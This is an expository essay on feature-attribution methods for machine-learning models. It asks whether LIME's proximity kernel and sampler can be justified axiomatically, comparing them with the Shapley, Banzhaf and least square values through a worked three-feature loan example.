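# Axiomatic and Heuristic Explanation Methods: Can LIME's Choice of Relevant Samples Be Justified?

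## How LIME explains a prediction and decides which samples count

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model without looking inside the model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?*, and Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025), in *Which LIME should I trust?*, counted more than 21,000 citing papers by January 2025. LIME makes many altered copies of the input, runs the model on each copy, and fits a simple formula to the outputs. The coefficients of that formula are the explanation. They might show a loan applicant that an approval depended mostly on income and hardly at all on age.

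LIME gives altered copies more weight the more closely they resemble the original. Ribeiro and colleagues state a formula for these weights but do not derive it from anything. SHAP, LIME's best-known rival, derives its weights from a short list of principles called axioms. Knowing where the weights enter LIME's calculation helps in judging whether they could be justified in the same way, and whether they need to be.

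### From an input to a fitted line

LIME first rewrites the input as features that a person can understand. A text classifier may work on word embeddings, long lists of numbers with no plain meaning, so LIME describes the text by which of its words are present. For an image, the features are superpixels, which are contiguous patches of similar colour. A photograph might have 70 or 100 of them. In both cases, the input x becomes x′, a vector of d ones, where d is the number of features.

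A perturbed sample is a string z′ in which some of the ones have been changed to zeros, each marking a removed feature. Most models cannot run on an input with missing features, so LIME replaces them. It fills a missing superpixel with grey or with the superpixel's average colour, and it replaces a missing word with a placeholder for an unknown word. The result is a real input z, for which the model f returns an output f(z).

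Nearly every rival method shares a more compact description of this step. The value function v(S) is the model's output when the features in the set S are kept and all others are removed. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, discuss three common ways to replace the removed features: with a fixed baseline value, a value drawn from the data at large, or a value drawn only from data that match the features in S. These can give different value functions for the same model. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, point out that drawing from all the data and drawing from matching data agree only when the features are statistically independent. Defining v therefore requires a judgement about how to replace removed features, before any weighting starts.

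With the outputs in hand, LIME looks for a local surrogate, a simple model g that imitates f near x. Ribeiro and colleagues define the explanation ξ(x) as

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

Here G is the family of simple models on offer, such as linear models or small decision trees. L measures how badly g imitates f, πₓ is the proximity kernel, which turns closeness to x into a weight, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. "Argmin" picks out the g that makes the bracket as small as possible. For linear surrogates the loss is a weighted sum of squared errors over the perturbed samples,

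L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

and the kernel is

πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

D is some measure of distance, and σ is the kernel width. A sample identical to x has distance 0 and weight 1. At a distance of σ the weight is 0.37, and at 2σ it is below 0.02.

Ribeiro and colleagues give cosine distance for text and straight-line distance for images as examples. *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) reports that the software instead defaults to cosine distance for images, with a width of 0.25 in a kernel that divides by twice the squared width. This is equivalent to a σ of about 0.35 in the notation above. The cosine distance between a perturbed sample and the intact input is 1 − √(|S|/d), where |S| is the number of features that remain, so the weight depends only on how many features are missing, not which ones. If the model has recognised a lion, a copy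 missing the lion's face gets the same weight as a copy missing an equal number of patches of grass.

The penalty Ω keeps the explanation short. Ribeiro and colleagues set it to infinity for any linear model with more than K non-zero coefficients, and to zero otherwise. Solving the resulting optimization problem exactly is intractable, so they first select K features with Lasso, a form of regression that sets weak coefficients to zero, and then fit those features by weighted least squares. The default image software uses ridge regression, which shrinks every coefficient a little. Garreau and Mardaoui find this shrinkage small enough to leave out of their analysis when there are 1,000 samples and about 100 superpixels.

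### How often, and how heavily

The kernel and the sampling procedure both affect which samples matter, because a sample that LIME never draws has no influence, whatever weight the kernel would give it.

The original LIME procedure picks the number of features to keep uniformly at random and then picks which ones. Image LIME flips a fair coin for each superpixel, which makes every subset equally likely. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024) describes text LIME as picking the number of words to remove uniformly at random and then picking a set of that size. In a text with 100 distinct words, one draw in 100 removes exactly one word, whereas only about one draw in 10²⁸ removes exactly one superpixel from an image with 100 superpixels.

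Tabular data is harder to perturb because there is no obvious way to switch off a value such as income. LIME usually draws new values for the columns and measures distance on a rescaled version of the data. *Green LIME* (2025) illustrates this for two features with a width of ¾·√2, roughly 1.06, and describes the sampling step, the width and the number of samples as "subject to ample discussion". *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) uses 200 samples with Gaussian perturbations and a width of 0.1. The user chooses the width, and these two values may not be directly comparable because the distances may be on different scales.

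Frequency and weight combine in a simple way. Suppose LIME draws subset S with probability p(S). After n draws, S has turned up about n·p(S) times, and each appearance adds its squared error multiplied by π(S). The total pull of S on the fit is then n·p(S)·π(S). The factor n is common to all subsets and drops out, which leaves

relevance of S = p(S) · π(S)

*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) writes LIME's loss as the expected value of kernel weight times squared error over the samples drawn. With many samples, doubling how often LIME draws a subset has the same effect as doubling that subset's kernel weight. Justifying how much each subset counts therefore requires justifying both the kernel and the sampler.

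In image LIME, the sampler can easily have more influence than the kernel over which samples count. With 100 superpixels, about 96 per cent of samples keep between 40 and 60 of them, so a method meant to be local is fitted mostly to images missing about half their content. The default kernel gives these samples weights from 0.34 to 0.67, a factor of two. Copies that closely resemble the original would get weights near 1, but they practically never appear. *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations* (2024) reports that as the number of superpixels goes from 50 to 200, the model's outputs on the samples vary less and less and the explanations become more "confused", and it attributes this to the sampling.

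The product rule describes the limit that LIME's coefficients approach as the number of samples grows. Garreau and Mardaoui prove that the coefficients concentrate around this limit, but the number of samples their theorem requires contains the factor e^(4/ν²), where ν is the kernel width in the software. At the default width, this factor is e⁶⁴, or about 6 × 10²⁷. They acknowledge that the guarantee is poor for small widths. LIME needs far fewer samples in practice, and in their test on a handwritten digit, runs with 1,000 samples came close to the predicted limit.

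### A loan model with three features

An example small enough to solve completely shows what the weights do. A loan model takes income (feature 1), employment (feature 2) and postcode (feature 3) as inputs. It returns 1, for approval, only if income and employment are both kept, and it ignores the postcode. Suppose that LIME draws the eight possible samples equally often, uses the cosine kernel exp(−(1 − √(|S|/d))²/σ²) with σ = 0.25, and fits a linear model with an intercept and no penalty.

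| Features kept | Model output | Kernel weight | Surrogate output |
|---|---|---|---|
| income, employment, postcode | 1 | 1 | 0.963 |
| income, employment | 1 | 0.583 | 0.982 |
| income, postcode | 0 | 0.583 | 0.072 |
| employment, postcode | 0 | 0.583 | 0.072 |
| income | 0 | 0.057 | 0.091 |
| employment | 0 | 0.057 | 0.091 |
| postcode | 0 | 0.057 | −0.820 |
| none | 0 | about 0 | −0.801 |

The fitted scores are 0.892 for income, 0.892 for employment and −0.019 for postcode, with an intercept of −0.801. The surrogate fits the samples with large weights well. Its predictions for the last two rows are far off, but those rows have such small weights that the errors add almost nothing to the weighted loss.

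The postcode scores −0.019 even though the model never uses it. The kernel gives more weight to samples with fewer features missing, which makes the presence of one feature correlated with the presence of the others. Approvals make up 45 per cent of the total weight among samples that keep the postcode and 84 per cent among those without it, because a sample missing the postcode gets substantial weight only if it keeps the other two features. Keeping the postcode is therefore associated with refusal under these weights. The income and employment coefficients account for most of that association, but not all of it, because a linear function cannot represent "both are required". The postcode coefficient accounts for a little of the remainder.

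Changing the sampler also changes the scores. With the same kernel, a sampler that first draws the number of kept features uniformly from 0 to 3 and then draws a subset of that size gives scores of 0.912, 0.912 and 0.001. The shift is small, but it moves the postcode's score from slightly negative to slightly positive.

Other weightings change the scores much more, even though the model stays the same. If all eight samples count equally, the scores are 0.5, 0.5 and 0. If only the intact input and the three samples with one feature missing count, and count equally, the scores are 1, 1 and 0. It would be hard to call either result wrong. For income, a score of 1 means that the applicant loses the loan if income alone is missing, while a score of 0.5 means that keeping income changes the decision in half of all the combinations of the other two features.

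### What an axiom is here

In the study of explanation methods, an axiom is a precise property that a method either has or lacks, whatever the dataset, rather than a truth too obvious to need proof. One reason Sarpong and Commey give for working with such properties is that a statement like "this method satisfies efficiency" is a theorem, so a new benchmark cannot overturn it. Another is that when two methods disagree about a prediction, their axioms often show what the disagreement is about.

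Four axioms matter most for LIME. Here φᵢ(v) is the score of feature i under the value function v, and N is the set of all features.

Linearity means that if a bank averages two credit models, the explanation of the average should be the average of the two explanations. In general, φᵢ(a·v₁ + b·v₂) = a·φᵢ(v₁) + b·φᵢ(v₂) for any numbers a and b.

Symmetry requires equal scores for features with identical effects. If v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every set S that contains neither i nor j, then φᵢ(v) = φⱼ(v).

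The dummy axiom deals with features that do nothing. If v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every S without i, then φᵢ(v) = 0.

Efficiency, which some papers call completeness, requires the scores to add up to the prediction minus the baseline output, which is the output with every feature removed: Σ φᵢ(v) = v(N) − v(∅).

For any given value function exactly one set of scores satisfies all four, the Shapley value. Sarpong and Commey note that LIME's kernel does not satisfy the Shapley axioms, and the loan model shows where it falls short. Income and employment play identical roles and both score 0.892, as symmetry demands. That is no accident, since the kernel looks only at how many features remain. Linearity holds as well. Lin and colleagues write the unpenalised fit as a fixed matrix, built from the subsets and their weights, multiplied by the list of model outputs, so combining two models combines their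 scores in the same proportion. (Lasso selection spoils this, because the K features that survive for a combined model need not be the ones that survive for its parts.)

The scores violate the dummy axiom because the postcode gets −0.019 instead of 0. They violate efficiency by much more. The three scores should add up to the prediction minus the baseline output, which is 1 − 0 = 1, but they add up to 1.764. Reading them as shares of the decision is therefore badly misleading.

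### Heuristic is not the same as unjustified

Lin and colleagues call LIME's exponential kernel "heuristic". Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) go further in *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* and write of an "arbitrary heuristic weight". Calling a choice heuristic means that somebody made it by judgement, without deriving it from stated principles. That is a different complaint from calling it unjustified, which means that no good reason supports it. Good reasons for a heuristic choice can be found after it is made.

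LIME's kernel has a partial justification. Ribeiro and colleagues require local fidelity, meaning that an explanation must match how the model behaves near the input. If that is the aim, errors far from the input should matter less than errors close to it, so the weights should fall with distance. This is a good argument, but it does not determine the formula, because many curves fall with distance. The all-or-nothing rule that gave the loan applicant scores of 1, 1 and 0 does too, and local fidelity gives no reason to choose between that rule and the exponential curve.

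Experiments also suggest that LIME works. Ribeiro and colleagues trained two kinds of readable model to use at most ten features per prediction, and LIME recovered more than 90 per cent of the features the models used. In another experiment, they deliberately built a bad classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Of 27 graduate students, 10 trusted the classifier before they saw LIME's explanations and 3 did afterwards, while the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. These results support LIME as a whole, but they provide little evidence for its particular kernel, because neither experiment compared kernels and a quite different one might have worked just as well.

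In the most useful version of the objection, Koriche and colleagues write LIME, SHAP's regression version and several other methods as one template, a weighted sum of squared errors plus a penalty, in which the weighting function varies. Their own proposal, like LIME, uses an exponential curve that falls with distance, but they argue that theirs is a probability distribution over inputs. It defines the expected error they want to keep small, which lets them prove bounds on that error.

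The gap is narrower than it sounds, because by the product rule LIME's relevances also define a probability distribution once they are rescaled to add up to 1. In the loan example, that distribution puts 34 per cent on the intact application, 20 per cent on each sample with one feature missing and 2 per cent on each sample with two missing. LIME's fit is the best linear approximation of the model for inputs that occur in those proportions. But LIME has no justification for using those proportions and no theorem about what follows from them. Koriche and colleagues supply a theorem, but they too let the user set the number that controls how fast the curve falls.

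## The case for deriving sample weights from the Shapley axioms

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) first decide what properties the scores should have, then work out which weighting produces scores with those properties. LIME starts with a weighting, and the scores follow from it. Lundberg and Lee describe LIME's kernel, loss and penalty as choices "made heuristically" and show what should replace them. The result is SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). Its KernelSHAP version, like LIME, fits a weighted linear model to perturbed samples.

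### Dividing the credit for a prediction

SHAP's scores come from game theory. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing what a group of players earn together, given what every smaller group could have earned without the rest. In an explanation, the features are the players and the value function v gives the earnings of each subset. The Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ(v) = Σ over all S without i of [ |S|! · (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

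The second bracket is the marginal contribution of feature i to S, which is how much the output changes when i joins S. The first bracket is the probability that exactly the members of S arrive before i if the features arrive one at a time in random order, as Sarpong and Commey explain. The Shapley value is therefore the average change in the output when feature i arrives.

The loan model has three features, which can be added in six orders. Its output changes from 0 to 1 once both income and employment have been added. Income comes after employment in three of the six orders, so it scores 0.5, and employment scores 0.5 for the same reason. The postcode never changes the output, so it scores 0.

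The four axioms give these numbers without the formula. The dummy axiom sets the postcode's score to 0, symmetry makes the other two scores equal, and efficiency makes them add up to 1. By the same reasoning, for any model that returns 1 when every feature in some group T is present and 0 otherwise, each feature in T must score 1/|T| and every other feature must score 0.

Game theorists call such all-or-nothing cases unanimity games, and Shapley's uniqueness theorem relies on them. Once the baseline output is subtracted, every value function can be written as a weighted sum of unanimity games in exactly one way. Linearity then fixes the scores for every model, so two people who accept the four axioms and agree on v will get the same scores. Suppose a lender's model gives 0.3 for income, a further 0.5 if employment is also present, and a further 0.2 if income, employment and postcode are all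 present. Income scores 0.3 + 0.5/2 + 0.2/3, or 0.617. Employment scores 0.317 and the postcode 0.067.

### Three properties, or four

Lundberg and Lee use a different list of axioms. They consider every explanation of the form g(z′) = φ₀ + Σ φᵢz′ᵢ, which includes LIME's linear surrogates, and require three properties.

Local accuracy means that g matches the model's output on the original input. If φ₀ is the baseline output, this is equivalent to the efficiency axiom.

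Missingness requires a score of 0 for any feature absent from the original input. It has no effect in LIME, because x′ is a string of ones and so no feature is absent. Missingness is easy to confuse with the dummy axiom, which covers features that are present but make no difference.

Consistency requires that if a feature's marginal contribution to every subset is at least as large in one model as in another, its score must be at least as large too. This property replaces both linearity and the dummy axiom. A feature that never affects the output has marginal contributions of zero, just as it would in a constant model, so applying consistency in both directions gives it the same score in both models. In the constant model all features are interchangeable and their scores add up to zero, so each scores zero, as the dummy axiom requires. Linearity follows from the economist H. Peyton Young's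 1985 theorem that only the Shapley value satisfies efficiency, symmetry and the game-theoretic version of consistency, since the Shapley value is linear.

That argument relied on symmetry, which is not on Lundberg and Lee's list. They state that consistency implies it, but *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (van Batenburg, 2025) gives a counterexample. Features are removed in a fixed order, and each is credited with the resulting drop in output. These scores have all three of Lundberg and Lee's properties. But if income is removed first in the loan model, income scores 1 and employment scores 0, although the two play identical roles.

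Van Batenburg proves a corrected theorem with symmetry as a fourth property. The correction barely weakens the axiomatic position, since hardly anyone would defend scores that depend on the order in which a lender lists its columns. But it changes what the theorem implies for rival methods. An additive method not based on Shapley values could satisfy local accuracy and consistency but violate symmetry, whereas Lundberg and Lee conclude that it must violate one of the first two. Sarpong and Commey still repeat the uncorrected version.

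### The weights that follow

Lundberg and Lee's second theorem turns these properties into a recipe for LIME's regression. Keep the squared error, set the penalty Ω to zero, count every subset once, and weight a subset S that keeps s of the d features by the Shapley kernel

π(S) = (d − 1) / [ C(d, s) · s · (d − s) ]

where C(d, s) is the number of subsets of size s. The fitted coefficients are then exactly the Shapley values. For four features the weights are as follows, with LIME's cosine kernel at σ = 0.25 for comparison.

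| Features kept | Number of samples | Shapley kernel, per sample | LIME's kernel, per sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | infinite | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.750 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.125 | 0.253 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.018 |
| 0 | 1 | infinite | about 0 |

The infinite weights arise because s · (d − s) is zero for the full set and the empty set. A least-squares fit must have zero error on a sample with infinite weight, so the surrogate has to match the model exactly on the intact input and on the input with everything removed. Covert and Lee (2021), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, write this as two constraints: φ₀ = v(∅) and Σ φᵢ = v(N) − v(∅). The second constraint is the efficiency axiom. Software doesn't have to handle infinite numbers, because the two equations eliminate two unknowns before fitting.

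These constraints can change the scores a good deal. For example, a lender might approve a loan only when all three features are present. With three features, the Shapley kernel gives the same weight to all six samples that contain one or two features, so it differs from equal weighting only by giving infinite weight to the samples with none or all of them. Equal weights on all eight samples give each feature a score of 0.25, which leaves a quarter of the decision unassigned. The infinite weights raise each score to one third.

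It is not obvious that a regression should return Shapley values at all. Van Batenburg gives a complete proof using matrices, but comparing two features at a time is quicker. Let w(s) be the weight on subsets of size s, and suppose the two constraints hold. Moving a tiny amount of score from feature j to feature i leaves the total unchanged, so at the best fit such a move cannot reduce the error. Subsets that contain both features, or neither, are unaffected by the move and drop out. The remaining subsets form pairs: for each set T that contains neither feature, T with i added and T with j added. Setting the net effect to zero gives

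φᵢ − φⱼ = the average over all T of [ v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) ], weighted by w(|T| + 1)

Subtracting the Shapley formula for j from the formula for i produces the same expression, with weights proportional to 1/C(d − 2, |T|). The two expressions therefore agree for every model if and only if w(s) is proportional to 1/C(d − 2, s − 1). As *Unifying and Optimizing Data Values for Selection via Sequential Decision-Making* (2025) points out, this differs from the Shapley kernel only by a constant factor. The differences between the scores and the sum of the scores are now both fixed, so the scores are uniquely determined.

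Lundberg and Lee acknowledge that a formulation equivalent to the regression result had appeared in econometrics work from 1988. Their contribution was to recognise that it fits LIME's template, which gave a reason to prefer one kernel over others in explanation methods.

### No preference for the neighbourhood of the input

The Shapley kernel gives the same weight to subsets of size s and size d − s. With four features, a sample that keeps one feature therefore has the same weight as a sample that removes one. LIME's kernel gives the sample that removes one about 41 times as much weight as the sample that keeps one. The methods differ most on the empty input, to which LIME gives almost no weight and whose output KernelSHAP must match exactly.

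The axioms do not mention distance. In a random order, a feature is as likely to come first as last, so its effect on an almost empty input matters as much as its effect on an almost complete one. Christoph Molnar explains the practical consequence in *Shapley Values*, a chapter in the current online edition of his textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*. Shapley values are not local in the sense of describing a neighbourhood, and a positive score does not mean that increasing the feature would increase the prediction.

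These axioms therefore don't help someone who wants to know how the model behaves near this input. KernelSHAP can still draw more samples near the input than LIME does. According to Covert and Lee, it draws subsets in proportion to the Shapley kernel and then counts every draw equally, so by the product rule each subset's relevance is its kernel weight. With 100 superpixels, about 29 per cent of the draws remove at most ten superpixels, and another 29 per cent keep at most ten. Only 8 per cent keep between 40 and 60, compared with 96 per cent in image LIME.

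### What the axioms are supposed to buy

The most direct benefit is that the Shapley axioms allow only one weighting, with no kernel width to adjust, so users can't choose the weights to suit themselves. Different sample weightings gave income scores of 0.5, 0.892 and 1 for the same loan model. A lender that wanted to play down a feature could try several kernel widths and publish the most convenient result, and nothing in LIME would rule this out.

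Some discretion remains, because the uniqueness theorem takes the value function as given. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) breaks an explanation method into three choices: how to remove features, which behaviour of the model to explain, and how to summarise the effects. The Shapley axioms settle only the third. A lender could still try several ways of replacing a missing income and pick the one whose explanation it prefers. But this would mean changing the definition of "missing", which an auditor can ask about more easily than a σ of 0.25.

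A second benefit is that the guarantees cover every model, including ones nobody has tested. Van Batenburg notes that a user can judge such a method by its axioms without having to understand its formula. LIME's failures show why this might matter. If we add 0.01 to the loan model's output whenever the postcode is present, the postcode always helps the applicant a little. LIME's unpenalised fit is linear in the outputs, so the postcode's score rises by 0.01, from −0.019 to −0.009. The score still has the wrong sign, whereas the postcode's Shapley value is 0.01. LIME's score also violates consistency, because it is lower than the 0 that the postcode would get in a model that refuses everyone, even though the postcode's marginal contributions are larger in the loan model. The error is small here, but LIME users have no theorem that bounds it for the next model.

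Only exact Shapley values are guaranteed to satisfy all the axioms, but computing them is rarely feasible because it requires the model's output on all 2ᵈ subsets of features, or about 10³⁰ for an image with 100 superpixels. KernelSHAP instead fits a sample of these subsets. Covert and Lee prove that its estimates converge to the exact values as the sample grows, and they found almost no bias in 250 repeated runs on a prediction from census income data. The scores always add up correctly because the constraints apply however few subsets are drawn. However, a finite sample can give a non-zero score to a feature that does nothing, which violates the dummy axiom. KernelSHAP's software also includes an optional penalty to shorten the explanation, although the theorem requires the penalty Ω to be zero.

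Efficiency is probably the benefit that matters most to an affected person. Molnar gives the example of a model that values a flat at €300,000 when the average prediction is €310,000. A nearby park might contribute €30,000, the floor area €10,000, the second-floor location nothing, and a ban on cats −€50,000. These contributions add up to the −€10,000 difference, so the owner can see how the model's features account for all of it. A refused loan applicant could get the same kind of account from Shapley values, but not from LIME's scores, which need not add up to the right total. *Explaining by Removing* calls the Shapley value the most complete of the summaries it compares, partly for this reason. A complete account can also be long, with a score for each of 100 superpixels, and Molnar concedes that people tend to prefer LIME's shorter explanations.

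Molnar's main objection to LIME is that it and similar methods assume the model behaves linearly near the input, "but there is no theory as to why this should work." A smooth function is approximately linear over a small enough region, but deleting a word or greying out half an image is not a small change, and a decision tree's output changes in jumps at any scale. If the linear model fits badly, it is unclear what LIME's coefficients mean.

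Like LIME, KernelSHAP fits a linear model, and the fit can be very poor. In the loan model, its surrogate returns 0.5 for an application with income alone, where the model returns 0, and it is off by the same amount on three more of the eight samples. This does not undermine the scores, which are average marginal contributions however nonlinear the model is. The regression is only a convenient way to compute them. This is a real advantage over LIME and a good answer to the claim that KernelSHAP is just LIME with a different kernel. But Molnar goes too far in calling the Shapley value the only explanation method with a solid theory, since weighting all subsets equally also produces scores that game theorists have derived from axioms.

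## The case that weighted regression already has axioms of its own

A regression that gives every subset the same weight returns each feature's Banzhaf value, which is its unweighted average marginal contribution over all subsets of the other features. Game theorists knew this decades before LIME. *Least Square Approximations and Linear Values of Cooperative Games* (Faigle and Grabisch, 2018) credits the result to Peter Hammer and Ron Holzman, who fitted an additive function to a game by ordinary least squares.

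LIME's surrogate is the same kind of fit, except that its samples have unequal weights. This raises the question of whether the axioms that game theorists found for such fits also cover LIME, and whether they constrain the weights.

### A family of values with its own axioms

Ruiz, Valenciano and Zarzuelo (1998), in *The Family of Least Square Values for Transferable Utility Games*, studied the scores that minimise the weighted squared errors of an additive fit, subject to the scores adding up to v(N). The weight w(s) of a subset may depend only on its size s. They named the results least square values, although, according to *The Least Square Values and the Shapley Value for Cooperative TU Games*, M. Keane had already solved the minimisation in the late 1960s. (Strictly, they measure each error relative to the average error. With the total fixed, this makes no difference to the solution.)

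Zhang, van den Brink and colleagues, in *Individual weighted excess and least square values*, give the explicit formula. If the baseline output is zero, it simplifies to

φᵢ = v(N)/d + (aᵢ − ā)/α

Here aᵢ is the sum of w(|S|) · v(S) over all incomplete subsets S that contain feature i, and ā is the average of these sums over the d features. The scaling factor α is the sum of w(s) · C(d − 2, s − 1) for s from 1 to d − 1. Each feature receives an equal share of the prediction, adjusted up or down according to how high the output is for subsets that contain it.

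Ruiz and colleagues characterised the family in two ways. The first uses linearity, efficiency, symmetry and two further conditions. One is that in inessential games, where the features don't interact and each adds a fixed amount to the output, each feature must score exactly the amount it adds. The other is monotonicity, which means roughly that a feature with a larger weighted average marginal contribution must not score lower. The second characterisation uses a reduced-game property and a condition on games with two features. The reduced-game property requires that if some features are removed along with their scores, and the rule is applied to the rest in a suitably defined smaller game, the remaining features keep the same scores. In a game with two features, each must score its stand-alone effect plus half of whatever the pair adds beyond their separate effects.

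These axioms are reasonable, and they give weighted regression an axiomatic basis. But they don't determine the kernel, because any positive weights that depend only on subset size give a member of the family. Zhang and colleagues report that linearity, efficiency and symmetry alone leave one free constant for every subset size from 1 to d − 1, or 99 constants for an image with 100 superpixels.

Adding the dummy axiom removes all this freedom and leaves only the Shapley value. In the loan model, the formula gives the postcode

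1/3 − (2/3) · w(2) / [w(1) + w(2)]

This is zero only if w(1) = w(2), as in the Shapley kernel.

Default LIME does not belong to the family, because it does not enforce efficiency. Adding the constraint makes the result worse. With LIME's kernel at σ = 0.25, the constrained scores are 0.637 for income, 0.637 for employment and −0.274 for the postcode. These scores add up to the correct total, but the postcode, which has no effect on the model's output, now has a score 14 times as far from zero as it had without the constraint.

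When weights depend only on size, the gaps between scores are (aᵢ − aⱼ)/α with or without the constraint, which only moves all the scores up or down by the same amount. LIME's scores for the loan add up to 1.764 instead of the required 1, so the constraint subtracts a third of the 0.764 excess from each feature's score, including the postcode's. Unpenalised LIME with such weights therefore ranks features exactly as a least square value would, so the axioms of Ruiz and colleagues cover its rankings, though not its scores.

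### Every linear score solves some least-squares problem

Faigle and Grabisch prove the much more general theorem that a scoring rule is linear if and only if it solves a least-squares problem with linear constraints. This theorem does not broadly justify regression-based explanations, or show that the Shapley value and LIME rest on the same foundation.

It supports neither, as the proof shows. Least squares fits numbers to a target, which in LIME is the list of the model's outputs on the perturbed samples. The theorem allows any target that depends linearly on v. To show that a linear rule f solves some least-squares problem, Faigle and Grabisch use f(v) itself as the target, so the closest vector is f(v).

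A rule that credits the whole prediction to whichever feature comes first in the alphabet is linear, so it solves a least-squares problem in this sense, though nobody would call it justified. If the target must be the model's outputs, the rule no longer solves such a problem. Suppose a model adds 0.3 for income and 0.5 for employment, with no interaction. An additive function fits its outputs exactly, so any regression with positive weights and no penalty must return 0.3 and 0.5. The alphabetical rule returns 0 for income and 0.8 for employment.

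Fitting the outputs therefore ensures that LIME satisfies the inessential-games condition for every kernel width, provided there is no penalty and the samples are varied enough to determine the coefficients. The choice of kernel then affects only how LIME divides the effects of interactions.

Faigle and Grabisch also correct a claim by Ruiz and colleagues that the constrained problem has a unique solution for any choice of weights. In general, a solution may not exist, or there may be more than one. The formula above divides by α, which in the loan model is w(1) + w(2). If both weights are zero, all scores that add up to 1 fit equally well. If the sum is negative, no best fit exists, because more extreme scores always reduce the weighted error. Individual weights can be negative as long as α is positive. The correction does not affect LIME, because its exponential weights are always positive.

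### LIME's record, axiom by axiom

*Explaining by Removing* works out which Shapley axioms a LIME-style fit satisfies for a general kernel and a general convex penalty.

Efficiency holds only if the kernel gives infinite weight to both the intact input and the empty one. LIME's formula gives finite weights at every kernel width, so the failure in the loan example is typical.

Symmetry holds if the kernel depends only on the number of features kept and the penalty treats all coefficients alike. If two features have identical effects, swapping their coefficients leaves the objective unchanged. The objective is strictly convex, so it has only one minimizer, and the two coefficients must be equal there.

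LIME satisfies additivity, the part of linearity about sums of models, if its regression has no penalty. Marginalism requires two models to get the same scores if every feature has the same marginal contributions in both. Two such models can differ only by a constant, which the surrogate's intercept absorbs, so LIME's scores don't change if the lender adds 0.1 to every output.

The dummy axiom is the difficult one. It holds for the Shapley kernel and for equal weights, but not for kernels in general.

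Adding a penalty to the regression can also violate axioms, and which ones depends on the penalty. Ridge regression, unlike Lasso, preserves additivity because its coefficients are still a fixed matrix multiplied by the outputs. But it violates the inessential-games condition because it shrinks coefficients that were exactly right. A hard limit on the number of features, as in the original LIME paper, can even break symmetry, because that penalty is not convex and the argument about swapped coefficients no longer applies. If LIME may report only one feature of the loan model, it has to drop either income or employment, although their roles are identical.

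Adding a ridge penalty to the Shapley regression is also a mistake. Because the scores must add up to a fixed total, the penalty pulls each one towards an equal share, and the postcode gets a positive score even though it has no effect on the model's output.

### Kernels that return familiar scores

*Explaining by Removing* identifies four kernels for which an unpenalised fit returns scores that already had names or uses.

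Putting equal weight on the intact input and on every sample with one feature missing, and zero weight on all other samples, gives leave-one-out scores, v(N) − v(N without i). The fit is exact because it has d + 1 samples and d + 1 unknowns. Putting all the weight on the empty input and on samples with a single feature gives each feature's effect when it is added to nothing. Equal weights on all samples give the Banzhaf values, and the Shapley kernel gives the Shapley values. All four sets of scores are averages of marginal contributions, so they all satisfy the dummy axiom, but they weight those contributions differently.

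Lin and colleagues argue that LIME's scores approach the Banzhaf values as the kernel width σ grows and leave-one-out scores as σ shrinks. The first limit is immediate, since every weight tends to 1. For the second, they give numerical evidence and say that a proof is difficult, but a short one exists. The leave-one-out fit has errors only on samples missing at least two features. As σ shrinks, the weights of those samples become negligible compared with the weight of a sample missing one. LIME's best fit cannot have a larger total weighted error than the leave-one-out fit, so its errors on the intact input and the d samples missing one feature must shrink to zero. Those d + 1 samples determine all the coefficients, so LIME's scores approach the leave-one-out scores.

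Lin and colleagues also report that LIME at its default widths is very close to the Banzhaf value when there are 10 to 25 features, but their measure of closeness is weak evidence for this. They compare the matrices that turn model outputs into scores, and with 20 features the Banzhaf matrix has a norm below 0.01, so many quite different methods would also appear close. They also consider only the kernel, which is reasonable for image LIME but not for text LIME, whose sampler does not draw all subsets equally often.

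For images, though, their conclusion is right. With 100 superpixels, nearly all samples keep between 40 and 60 of them, and in that range, removing one more lowers a sample's weight by only about 3 per cent at the software's default width. In practice, image LIME therefore estimates approximately the average effect of each superpixel when half of the picture is missing.

Lin and colleagues offer stability as a reason to like that outcome. They measure how much the scores can change for a given change in the model's outputs, using straight-line distance for both. Among methods that satisfy symmetry and whose scores always lie between a feature's smallest and largest marginal contributions, the Banzhaf value is the most stable and leave-one-out is the least. With ten features, the largest possible ratio of score change to output change is 0.06 for Banzhaf, 0.45 for Shapley and 3.3 for leave-one-out.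 Averaging over many samples cancels errors, but a very local method has few samples to average.

However, this ranking depends on how the outputs change. Lin and colleagues derive the same bound for all three methods when every output can move by up to a fixed amount, all in the worst possible direction.

### Weights that fall by a constant factor

The Shapley and Banzhaf kernels lack LIME's preference for samples close to the input, and leave-one-out keeps it by ignoring almost every sample. A better compromise satisfies the dummy axiom and keeps a smooth preference for nearby samples.

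Let the weight fall by the same factor each time a feature is removed, so that a sample with r features missing has weight e^(−λr) for some positive λ. This is a product with one factor for each missing feature. After rescaling so that the weights add up to 1, it becomes

w(S) = p^|S| · (1 − p)^(d − |S|), where p = 1 / (1 + e^(−λ))

This weight is the probability of getting exactly the subset S if each feature is kept independently with probability p. If p = 0.9, removing one more feature divides the weight by 9.

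Marichal and Mathonet (2010), in *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games*, show that a regression with these weights returns the weighted Banzhaf values,

φᵢ = Σ over all S without i of p^|S| · (1 − p)^(d − 1 − |S|) · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

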